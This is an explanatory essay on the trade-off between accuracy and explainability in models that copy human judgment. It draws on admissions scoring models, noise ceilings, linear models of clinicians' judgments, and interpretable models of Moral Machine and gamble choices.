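# Model Complexity, Human Judgment and Partial Explanation: Must Accurate Models Be Hard to Explain?

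## What it means to copy a judgment and to explain the copy

A judgment model is a model trained to give the same answers as a person or a group of people. Engineers build such models to grade essays, recognise faces, pick the chatbot answer that people would prefer, and rate university applicants. In admissions, for example, an officer reads a file of grades, test scores, letters and essays, and rates the applicant. The model receives all or part of the same file and produces its own rating. The more closely its ratings match the officer's over many files, the better the copy.

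People often make two claims about such models. The first is that copying a judgment well takes a complex model, because an experienced reader weighs more things, in more combinations, than a short formula can include. The second is that a complex model can be explained only partially, because any account of how it works will describe some of its behaviour correctly and miss or misdescribe the rest. If both claims are true, a university must choose between a model that copies its officers closely and one whose reasons it can state. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) gives a careful version of this conclusion, that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Researchers dispute this, and the dispute is hard to settle partly because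 "copy", "complex" and "explain" each have more than one meaning.

Universities have tried very different kinds of models. For its 2013 PhD admissions, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used *GRADE*, a formula that Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) had fitted to 1,467 past applications. GRADE adds up weighted features (properties of the case, such as a grade average above a certain level) and converts the sum into a probability that the committee will admit the applicant. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) started instead with RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on books and Wikipedia. They trained it further on 3,131 short essays in which admissions officers had marked whether each of seven qualities, including leadership and perseverance, was present.

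### Scoring the copy

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the right answer, which for a copy is the answer the person gave. Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly drawn positive case, such as an admitted applicant, above a randomly drawn negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model scores every positive case above every negative one.

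Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. GRADE matched the committee's decision on 87.1 percent of the 588 applicants in 2013, but the committee rejected 84.4 percent of them, so a rule that rejected everybody would have been only 2.7 points less accurate. Waters and Miikkulainen make this point and look instead at how well GRADE sorts applicants. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections, but was far less reliable in the middle of the pool.

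### Three things a copy might be for

Suppose the officer underrates applicants from small rural schools. If the goal is to predict her ratings, a perfect model underrates them too. If the goal is to match the quality of her judgment, the model's ratings may differ from hers on many files, as long as they are no worse overall. If the goal is to predict the outcome her judgment is about, such as who will graduate, the model can be built without her ratings. *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a paper by Rorer from the early 1970s, drew part of this distinction by separating the study of what a decision maker does from the study of how well he does it.

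Virginia Tech uses the prediction alone of a reader's score to check admissions essay scores. Two people used to score each essay, but according to the university's *FAQs* (2025) on its admissions process, a language model has replaced one of them. The model is used to confirm the remaining reader's score, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale.

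Lira and colleagues pursued all three goals with the same essays. Their models' scores correlated 0.60 on average with the officers' ratings, while the officers correlated only 0.28 with one another. To check quality, they measured how well each set of ratings predicted graduation within six years. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.587 and the copied ratings 0.603, a difference that could be due to chance. They then trained a network to predict graduation directly, without the officers' ratings. On essays it had not seen, the network reached an AUC of 0.626, compared with 0.568 for a forecast based on the copied ratings. So the essays contained information about graduation that the seven qualities did not capture.

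The goals of copying a judgment and forecasting an outcome can differ much more than this. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. The correlation was 0.19, though only 23 students had usable committee ratings. A formula fitted to the later ratings, using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college, reached 0.38, and the same three features with equal weights reached 0.48. A perfect copy of the committee would still have had a correlation of only 0.19. So if a short formula forecasts success better than the officer does, that isn't evidence that a short formula can copy her. The claim that copying takes complexity is about reproducing her answers, whether they are good or bad.

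### Noisy targets and the noise ceiling

Disagreement among officers can limit how closely any model follows an officer's judgment. Suppose that in every case of a certain kind 80 percent of officers answer "admit" and 20 percent answer "reject", and that the file contains no information about which sort of officer is reading it. A model that always predicts "admit" is right 80 percent of the time. A model that predicts "reject" in a share q of these cases is right in a share 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.8 − 0.6q, which is worse for any q above zero. The officers' answer is a noisy target, one that the available information does not determine. The 80 percent is a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the randomness in the answers, regardless of computing power.

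The ceiling depends on the measure. If 80 percent of officers would admit half of the files and 20 percent would admit the other half, the best possible model, which predicts both percentages exactly, has an accuracy of 80 percent, an AUC of 0.80 and a correlation with the individual decisions of 0.6. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows that the ceiling for the correlation is the square root of the predictable share of the variance, here √(0.09/0.25). A copy with a correlation of 0.6 can therefore be mediocre or perfect, depending on the ceiling.

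The ceiling also depends on the information the model is given. If the 20 percent who reject are always the same few officers, then adding the reading officer's name to the file makes the apparent noise predictable, and the ceiling rises to 100 percent.

Averaging the ratings of several readers also raises the ceiling on correlation. The same problem arises with brain recordings, and Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the ceiling for an average of n noisy measurements as √(S/(S + N/n)). For admissions, S would be the variance in ratings that comes from the files and N the variance that comes from the individual reading. If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for one reader's rating, 0.89 for the average of four and 0.97 for the average of sixteen.

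If the officers' errors are independent, the correlation of 0.28 between their ratings equals the predictable share of the variance, S/(S + N). The highest correlation a model can reach with a single rating is the square root of that share, about 0.53. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that researchers often confuse these two quantities. The essay models' 0.60 exceeds 0.53, which suggests that the comparison used the two officers' ratings combined; for an average of two, the limit would be about 0.66. A model tested against combined ratings has an easier target than one officer tested against another. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) removed most of this advantage in three sets of software quality ratings by also scoring each human rater against the median of the remaining raters. Overall, the models that the original studies had reported as best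 then fell below the human baseline.

Admissions ratings are noisy. Reviewers in the Texas department, scoring files from 0 to 5, came within 0.2 points of each other on only 50.3 percent of them, and Waters and Miikkulainen conclude that no system will ever predict such a committee perfectly. Other judgments are nearly noise-free. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 machine-generated answers, and their scores correlated 0.967 on average, so almost any sizeable disagreement between a model and these raters is the model's error. Even tasks that sound similar can differ greatly in noise. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a colleague they know, but they do disagree about how alike two faces look. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) includes a noise ceiling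 because a model that makes one prediction for everybody cannot match participants who differ among themselves.

Noise also hides differences between models. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, write a person's answer as y = f(x) + noise, where f is the regular part of the judgment. The expected squared error of a model g is then

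E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Take a simple model that misses f by 0.1 on this scale and a complex one that captures f exactly. With a noise variance of 1 their errors are 1.1 and 1.0, and the complex model looks slightly better. With a noise variance of 0.01 they are 0.11 and 0.01, an elevenfold difference. The simple model has missed exactly as much of the judgment in both cases.

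### What "complex" can mean

Parameters, the numbers that training sets, are the easiest thing to count. Agrawal and colleagues modelled millions of choices in moral dilemmas with a formula of 22 parameters and with a neural network of more than 3,000. But the count can overstate how many numbers a reader has to consider. GRADE had 427 weights, but only 58 were nonzero after training because the training procedure penalised large weights.

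Those 58 are closer to a second meaning, the size of the formula a person must follow to get from the file to the answer. According to Crook and colleagues, the burden on that person depends on the way features combine and the kind of representation, as well as on length. A yes-or-no question in a decision tree, for example, is easier to grasp than a pattern spread over thousands of artificial neurons.

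A third meaning is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats interpretability as analogous to it. This length is a property of the function, so it is the same however the model is built. A network with ten million weights that turned out to add grade average to test score would have a one-line program. Conversely, a few dozen lines of code could scramble an applicant's number through a thousand rounds and decide admission by the last digit, though the same rule written as one formula would fill a book.

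The claim that a good copy must be complex holds for every possible model only if no short program can reproduce the officer's answers. That is hard to establish. No general method finds the shortest program, so a long search that finds no short one is evidence but not proof. The length of the shortest program also depends on its input. A rule that rewards leadership takes one line if the input includes a feature that reads "leadership: yes", but a program given only the letters of the essay must first recognise leadership in whatever words the applicant chose.

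### What counts as explaining the copy

An interpretable model is one whose whole computation a person can follow, such as a short rule list, a small tree or a sum of one-feature curves. GRADE comes close, since anyone in the department could look up that undergraduate grades counted and that graduate grades had zero weight. Its developers also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin. These features got zero weight too, and the developers took this as a sign that the committee decided on merit. But a zero weight shows only that a feature added nothing useful to the others, which may carry some of the same information. The university later pledged to stop using GRADE over fears of bias, according to the AI Incident Database.

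A black box is a model whose computation is too large or complicated for a person to follow, even when every number in it is visible. RoBERTa's weights are public, but there are more than a hundred million of them, and an applicant could not learn from them why her essay scored low on leadership.

For such a model one can try a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Lira and colleagues used a form of feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output, and found that words such as "president", "leader" and "captain" raised the leadership score. This is somewhat reassuring, but their model for prosocial purpose, the wish to help others, gave an extremely high score to a sentence about donating heroin to a children's shelter. A list of the words that matter in ordinary essays can be correct without revealing such errors,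 so it is only a partial explanation.

Another post-hoc method is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model trained on the outputs of the complex one. For the essay model, it might be a checklist of four questions, fitted to the model's scores rather than the officers' ratings. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces those scores. Fidelity does not measure agreement with the officers. If the checklist matches the model's yes-or-no answer on 90 percent of files, and the model matches the officers' answer on 80 percent, the checklist may match the officers' answer on anywhere from 70 to 90 percent.

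Crook and colleagues use "fidelity" more strictly, for an explanation that reflects how the model computes as well as what it computes. The difference matters in practice because an explanation that only matches a model's past outputs can fail on new cases. Suppose every past applicant from an elite school had high grades, and nobody else did. A checklist based on school would perfectly reproduce the past decisions of a model that used only grades, but it could fail on the first applicant who had high grades without an elite school, or the reverse.

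Much of the difficulty in following a model comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In GRADE, a high verbal test score helped only applicants who also had a high quantitative score. A weighted sum of the separate scores cannot express such combinations, so the developers had to add them as features. Rorer describes an admissions rule under which one poor result is enough to reject an applicant, however strong the rest of the file. Under that rule, how much good grades help depends on the applicant's other scores. With 58 features, there are 1,653 pairs and 30,856 triples, any of which could matter.

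## Where a weighted sum reproduces an expert's judgment

Since the 1950s psychologists have tested whether experts really use so many combinations by trying the simplest alternative, a weighted sum with no interactions. If a weighted sum reproduces a judge's ratings about as well as the judge reproduces her own on a second try, then copying her ratings requires no interactions. Dawes recounts that Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, had already suggested in 1923 that such formulas could reveal how corn judges made up their minds.

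### Fitting a formula to one judge

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out the procedure for clinicians, but it works the same way for an admissions officer. The researcher begins by turning every file into the same short list of numbers, such as grade average, test score and a code from 1 to 5 for the strength of the letters. (Psychologists call these given features cues.) Hoffman insisted on this step because otherwise nobody can know what information the judge used. The officer then rates perhaps a hundred files, seeing only those numbers. Next comes a regression, a standard calculation that finds the weights a, b and c and the constant d for which

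a × grades + b × test score + c × letters + d

comes closest to her ratings, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. If the researcher has first put all the features on a common scale, the weights are comparable. A weight of 0.6 for grades and 0.2 for letters means that a typical difference in grades moves the predicted rating three times as far as a typical difference in letters. Finally, the researcher tries the formula on files that played no part in the fitting, because a regression with few cases per feature partly fits accidents. Nothing in the procedure requires knowing how the students turned out.

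A feature's weight may not show how much the judge relied on it. Hoffman gives an example with two features that correlate 0.71 with each other. The first correlates 0.40 with the ratings and the second not at all, yet the regression gives them weights of 0.80 and −0.57. The second feature gets its large weight only because it corrects the first, and it would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it.

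Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine features, then did so again several days later. The weighted sum correlated 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and 0.83 with the second's. The first judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.88 with each other, and the second's correlated 0.84. The noise ceilings are the square roots of those figures, about 0.94 and 0.91. The weighted sum therefore reproduced all the repeatable variation in the first judge's ratings but missed about 18 percent of it in the second's.

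### Twenty-nine psychologists and their formulas

The best-known test used profiles of scores from a long questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Clinicians believed that the pattern of the profile, rather than any sum of its scores, separates psychotic patients from neurotic ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate the profiles of 861 patients, each with a clear diagnosis, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, later fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, not to the diagnoses, with one weight for each of 11 questionnaire scales.

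The formulas correlated 0.77 on average with the psychologists' ratings they were modeled on. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnosis, and the typical formula 0.31. The difference was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they came from.

The formulas' advantage also held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to half of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the other half, the formulas were more accurate in 86 percent of comparisons. The figure was 79 percent when he fitted them to a seventh of the patients, or 123 profiles, and 72 percent when he used a tenth. But among 181 patients from one of the seven clinical settings, the typical psychologist reached 0.20 and the typical formula only 0.13.

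Averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling them. The mean of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. A formula fitted to that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33.

### The lens model equation

It may seem odd that a copy can be more accurate than its original. The explanation comes from the lens model, a scheme of the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which the judgment and the true answer are two separate functions of the same features. The researcher fits one weighted sum to the judge's ratings and another to the diagnoses. The judge's accuracy r, the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, is then

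r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

The terms, with Goldberg's averages over all 861 patients, are these:

- Rₑ, 0.46, is the correlation between the diagnoses and the weighted sum that predicts them best.
- Rₛ, 0.77, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them.
- G, 0.68, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas, and shows how well the judge's weights suit the task.
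- C, 0.08, is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge's departures from her own formula tend to be in the right direction.

The first half of the equation gives 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second gives 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05. Their sum is 0.29, close to the observed 0.28 (a product of averages need not equal the average of the products). Replacing the judge with her formula raises Rₛ to 1, because a formula matches its own output exactly, so the first half rises from 0.24 to 0.31. It also removes the second half, along with whatever nonlinear skill the judge had, so a loss of 0.05 offsets most of the 0.07 gain.

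For the averaged psychologist, by contrast, the loss is larger than the gain. Averaging has already removed most of the inconsistency, so Rₛ is 0.89 and removing the rest gains only 0.04. C is 0.13, and dropping the second half of the equation loses 0.05.

Rₛ is often called consistency, but it can fall below 1 either because the judge is erratic or because she steadily follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings helps to separate these causes, because it cancels nearly all of their independent errors. Even so, the formula missed about a fifth of the variance in the averaged ratings. Part of that may come from the design, which made the psychologists spread their ratings over the same fixed distribution within each setting. The rest is probably something they did in common that a weighted sum of the scales cannot express. The formulas were good copies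 of the psychologists' judgment, but the part they missed contained some skill.

Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covered 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. On average, a weighted sum correlated 0.80 with the judge's own answers. The judges' answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, while their weighted sums had an estimated correlation of 0.64. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that weighted sums were more accurate overall, but with exceptions. In one study where clinicians estimated patients' IQ from Rorschach inkblot test scores, the weighted sums were less accurate than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17.

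### How little the exact weights matter

To test whether a formula that is more accurate than a judge has captured her expertise, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each feature's effect, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour, and drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of five tasks. They also tried equal weights. The numbers below are correlations with the true answer.

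| Task | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
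| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights were about as accurate as the judges' own, and equal weights were more accurate in every task. The judges contributed mainly by choosing the features and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

One reason is that different weighted sums of the same features tend to agree. Dawes notes that if X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. If X and Y themselves correlate 0.5, the two sums correlate 0.93. Prediction therefore doesn't require the exact weights, but explanation is harder because ratings that fit one set of weights well will often fit a rather different set nearly as well.

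A sum can approximate even a rule made entirely of interactions. In Yntema and Torgerson's experiment, people learned to estimate the value of an ellipse from its size, shape and shade. The true value was the sum of the three pairwise products of those features. An equally weighted sum of the features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

A weighted sum works when each feature pushes the judgment in the same direction whatever the other features are, but it can fail completely when that direction depends on the other features. Suppose an officer rates applicants by multiplying two independent scores, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. The sum of the scores correlates 0.95 with her ratings, because raising either score always raises the product. If she first subtracts 3 from each score, she favours applicants with two high scores or two low ones over those with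 one of each, and the sum's correlation with her ratings is exactly zero.

### What a good fit leaves open

A weighted sum that matches a judge's ratings is weak evidence that she adds anything up. Hoffman illustrated this with two formulas, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY). They always give the same answer for positive numbers, so no set of judgments could show which one the judge uses. He called such models "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula describes each mineral correctly but incompletely. Similarly, a model can match every rating without showing how the judge reached it.

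Hoffman also studied a counselling psychologist, whom he calls Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and described a more complicated process at length. D looked for high scores on at least two of three key scales, paid little attention to middling scores, and considered four other scales in pairs, counting a pair only when both scores were extreme. Hoffman turned this account into a formula with products and curves. The formula correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scales correlated 0.91.

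The complexity that D described was not needed to predict his ratings. This doesn't prove that he was wrong about himself, since Hoffman's formula may have translated his description badly. D was also only one person.

The other limit is that people had to identify the features before the formula could combine them. The clearest case in Dawes's review is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors coded features of each slide and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors could see which features mattered but combined them poorly, while the formula could not have identified the features from the slides. A model that starts from raw images or text has to identify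 the features as well as combine them.

Even when the inputs are already numbers, how they are coded affects how accurate the formula is. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, compared with 72 percent for the formulas fitted to their judgments, and 77 percent of the officers were more accurate than their own formulas. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the formulas again, 72 percent of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modeled.

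Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks in which researchers supplied the feature values with tasks in which judges had to find them. Among tasks with more than three features, a weighted sum correlated 0.83 with the judge's answers when the values were supplied and 0.75 when they were not. Across all tasks, the term C was 0.03 with supplied values and 0.13 without, which suggests that judges who looked for themselves used information that the formula left out. The formulas' advantage over the judges was also smaller when the values were not supplied. Karelaia and Hogarth found a smaller advantage over experienced judges too, but Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear effect of expertise.

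### The weights people say they use

The fitted formula does not show how a judge reached his ratings. To get the judges' own accounts, Hoffman had them divide 100 points among the features according to their importance. One of the two intelligence judges gave a division close to the fitted weights. The other, whose ratings the weighted sum had reproduced completely, was well off on three of the nine features. Psychologist D gave both of his paired combinations more importance than they had in his ratings. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

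In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a very different setting. They used descriptions of 16 work emails that differed in four yes-or-no features: urgency of the request, high effort to reply, importance of the sender and whether the task was routine. Each of 50 people saw 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have AI draft the reply, which gave 750 choices.

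Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important feature, slightly ahead of effort. But effort had the strongest effect on their actual choices, and urgency had no detectable effect. They mentioned urgency in 20 percent of the reasons they gave right after a choice and in 66 percent of their reflections at the end.

Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with fixed weights. Weights based on the participants' ranking predicted 57.7 percent of choices correctly, equal weights 58.9 percent, and weights fitted to the choices themselves 61.3 percent. The last figure somewhat overstates accuracy, since those weights were fitted to the same choices they had to predict. The gap between ranking-based and equal weights is only nine choices out of 750. The study also fitted one set of weights to everybody. If urgency made some people more likely to choose AI help and others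 less likely, its average effect could be near zero even though many people took urgency into account.

The same study is a modern test of whether interactions matter. Four kinds of statistical model, including a small neural network, predicted an average of 59.7 percent of the choices from the four features alone, and 59.5 percent when the researchers added all six two-way interactions. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 55.2 percent of the time. The interactions did not improve prediction, but the test was unlikely to detect them. Lai and colleagues coded each pair by the differences between the two emails and multiplied those differences to form the interactions. Suppose urgency matters only when a reply takes effort. Urgency should then decide between two emails that both take effort to answer, and make no difference between two easy ones. But both pairs have the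 same code, because the emails in each differ only in urgency. No one judged the same pair twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown, and 60 percent may be close to it. Small interactions are easier to detect in the far larger sets of choices that researchers now use to train neural networks.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that people do know their own weights. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person. Stated and fitted weights correlated 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. The team described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who guessed a correlation of 0.44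 on average. Other people who saw a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy did worse than the participant, so participants were not merely inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

These conditions made self-knowledge easier. Morris and colleagues showed participants the features directly and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, whereas Lai and colleagues had worked theirs into short stories. In the home studies, about half of the participants used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these participants were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). Morris and colleagues also argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everybody computes a full weighted sum. In their own data, only about 40 percent did, and the rest used shortcuts such as choosing by a single feature.

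People were much less accurate about these methods than about the weights. Only 35 to 47 percent correctly reported which of three shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17 percent by chance. Many participants could therefore give only a partial explanation of their own choices, saying what had mattered to them and roughly how much, but not how they had put it together.

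## How much a simple model of human choices misses

With millions of judgments instead of a few hundred, researchers can measure what a simple model misses and use the result to improve it. Agrawal and colleagues call their way of doing this scientific regret minimization. It has four steps:

1. Fit a simple, readable model to a very large set of human choices.
2. Train a neural network on the same choices, without building in any theory of how people choose.
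3. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most, and treat the network's prediction as the better estimate of what people do.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, add a rule for it to the simple model, and repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the network.

The "regret" is for errors that the simple model could have avoided, because the network shows that the answers were predictable.

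### Why not compare the model with the data?

The cases where the simple model differs most from people's actual answers can be a poor guide to what it misses, because in a large data set the biggest differences are often due to chance. Suppose that 100 people answer each dilemma and that people in general are evenly split on all of them. Chance typically moves the observed percentage by about 5 points, but the largest chance deviation is about 14 points among 100 such dilemmas and about 20 among 10,000.

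Against the raw answers, the simple model's average squared error is again E[(f − g)²] + σ², its real misses plus the noise. If f̂ is the network's prediction, the average squared difference between the two models is

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

Two terms that depend on the network's errors replace the noise term, σ². Those errors shrink as the network trains on more data, while σ² stays the same. Once the two terms add up to less than σ², the network shows the simple model's real misses more accurately than the data do. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted new choices better than the simple model did. With small samples, the simple model predicted them better.

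The equation also cannot reveal a mistake that the network and the simple model share, because f̂ then equals g and the difference is zero.

### Fifteen million moral decisions

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill. They used 15,226,477 decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contain up to twenty kinds of character, such as girls, male doctors, criminals and dogs.

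The starting model gives each kind of character a weight and adds up the weights in each group. It adjusts a group's total if saving that group would require the car to swerve, and again if the group is crossing illegally, which makes 22 weights in all. If the left and right groups' totals are L and R, the predicted probability that a person saves the left group is e^L/(e^L + e^R). This is 50 percent when the totals are equal and 73 percent when the left total is 1 higher.

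The network had more than 3,000 parameters and took as input 42 numbers that fully described each dilemma. The researchers tested every model on dilemmas that were not in its training data, except for the lookup table in the last row below.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing only (2 weights) | 63.0 | 0.631 |
| Characters only (20 weights) | 71.9 | 0.779 |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6 | 0.814 |
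| With six contrasts between groups | 76.0 | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8 | 0.833 |
| Lookup table of people's actual answers | 80.4 | 0.890 |

The model with 22 weights achieved more than 95 percent of the network's improvement over a coin toss, but its predictions for some dilemmas were far off. In one, the car was heading for humans crossing illegally and could swerve into animals crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 70 percent of people would let the car hit the humans. The network predicted 27 percent, and the true figure was 30 percent. The simple model went wrong because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in weight between the humans and the animals. The researchers therefore added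 a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

The raw data would have suggested the opposite. The simple model's largest error against the data was on a dilemma in which 99.4 percent of 649 people apparently let the car kill four humans to spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 percent did so. Chance cannot produce such a gap with 649 people, so the cause was probably a fault in the data. The network predicted 17 percent, smoothing the oddity away, but it might equally smooth away a real peculiarity of a single dilemma.

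The next group of large misses involved dilemmas that set old people against young ones. This contrast and the previous one were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so the researchers added all six to the model. The other four were male against female, fat against fit, high status against low, and more characters against fewer. In later rounds, the researchers separated pregnant women and doctors from other humans, divided age more finely, and combined the contrasts with the car's position and the crossing signal.

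The rule about humans and animals introduced a new error by overestimating people's willingness to save criminals. The researchers added a separate rule for choices between criminals and animals, then tested the effect on new participants because a pattern found by searching through errors might be due to chance. When the car was heading for a person crossing legally, 88 percent of participants saved a homeless man over a dog, but only 65 percent saved a criminal.

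### What the extra 1.2 points cost

The final model has 211 features, the original 22 plus nine for each of 21 contrasts. Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable, and anyone can calculate its predictions by hand, but its weights are easy to misread. A man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but this does not mean that people value them almost equally, because the preference for humans appears in a separate weight of 1.034 on the contrast between humans and animals. Eight more weights adjust this preference for the car's position and the crossing signal. A reader has to combine all these weights to learn how the model treats dogs.

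The network had learned the six contrasts by itself. Adding them as inputs improved its performance on small samples but made almost no difference on large ones. Agrawal and colleagues count such a contrast as at least a twenty-way interaction, because a model that starts from the character counts has to consider every kind of character to establish that one group contains only humans and the other only animals.

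Searching mechanically through smaller interactions did not work nearly as well. The researchers started with another model that had 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those with no clear effect. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8 percent, lower than the readable model had reached after one round. People already have the concepts "human" and "animal", so they can write one short rule in place of an enormous number of interactions.

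How much both models still miss is unclear. The 80.4 percent in the table comes from predicting the majority answer to each dilemma, then scoring that prediction on the same answers used to find the majority. This overstates the noise ceiling when few people answered a dilemma. If the population is evenly split and three people answer, the majority answer will match 75 percent of their choices on average, although nobody could predict more than 50 percent in advance. The true ceiling is therefore somewhere between the network's 76.8 percent and 80.4 percent.

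### Choices between gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) studied a task that researchers have been developing theories about for much longer. People chose between two gambles, each a list of payoffs and their probabilities. The study analysed choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, whereas the largest earlier data set had fewer than 300. The full collection has over 13,000 pairs, according to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*.

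Peterson and colleagues began with classic theories and relaxed their assumptions one at a time. In the simplest theory, a gamble is worth its average payoff, Σ x·p, where x is a payoff and p its probability. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its subjective value, giving Σ u(x)·p. Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a subjective weight, giving Σ u(x)·π(p). Economists and psychologists have proposed many formulas for the curves u and π. Peterson and colleagues instead used small neural networks to learn the curves from the data, so they tested each theory in close to its best possible form.

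The researchers counted how often each model favoured the same gamble as most participants. Expected utility with a learned curve matched the majority on 81.4 percent of the pairs, and prospect theory on 82.3 percent. A network that could combine all the numbers in any way reached 84.8 percent. These percentages are not comparable with the Moral Machine's, because a majority's choice is less noisy than one person's.

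The classic theories mainly missed that the value of a gamble depends on the alternative. Performance improved markedly when the researchers let the subjective value of a payoff depend on the payoffs in both gambles, but only slightly when they let it depend just on the other payoffs in the same gamble.

The researchers then looked at where the classic theories differed most from the unrestricted network. Two types of problem stood out, those in which every payoff of one gamble was better than every payoff of the other and those that set likely losses against high uncertainty. The researchers built a model with two payoff curves and two probability curves. It blends the curves differently for each pair of gambles and uses a fixed choice probability when one gamble is plainly better. Its predictions matched the majority's choice on 84.15 percent of pairs, within 0.7 percentage points of the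 unrestricted network.

This model is only partly readable. Anyone can plot its four curves, which resemble those in the classic theories, but two more neural networks determine the blend of curves for each gamble. Peterson and colleagues report that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predict which payoff curve the model uses. This is a post-hoc explanation of the blending networks, which remain a black box.

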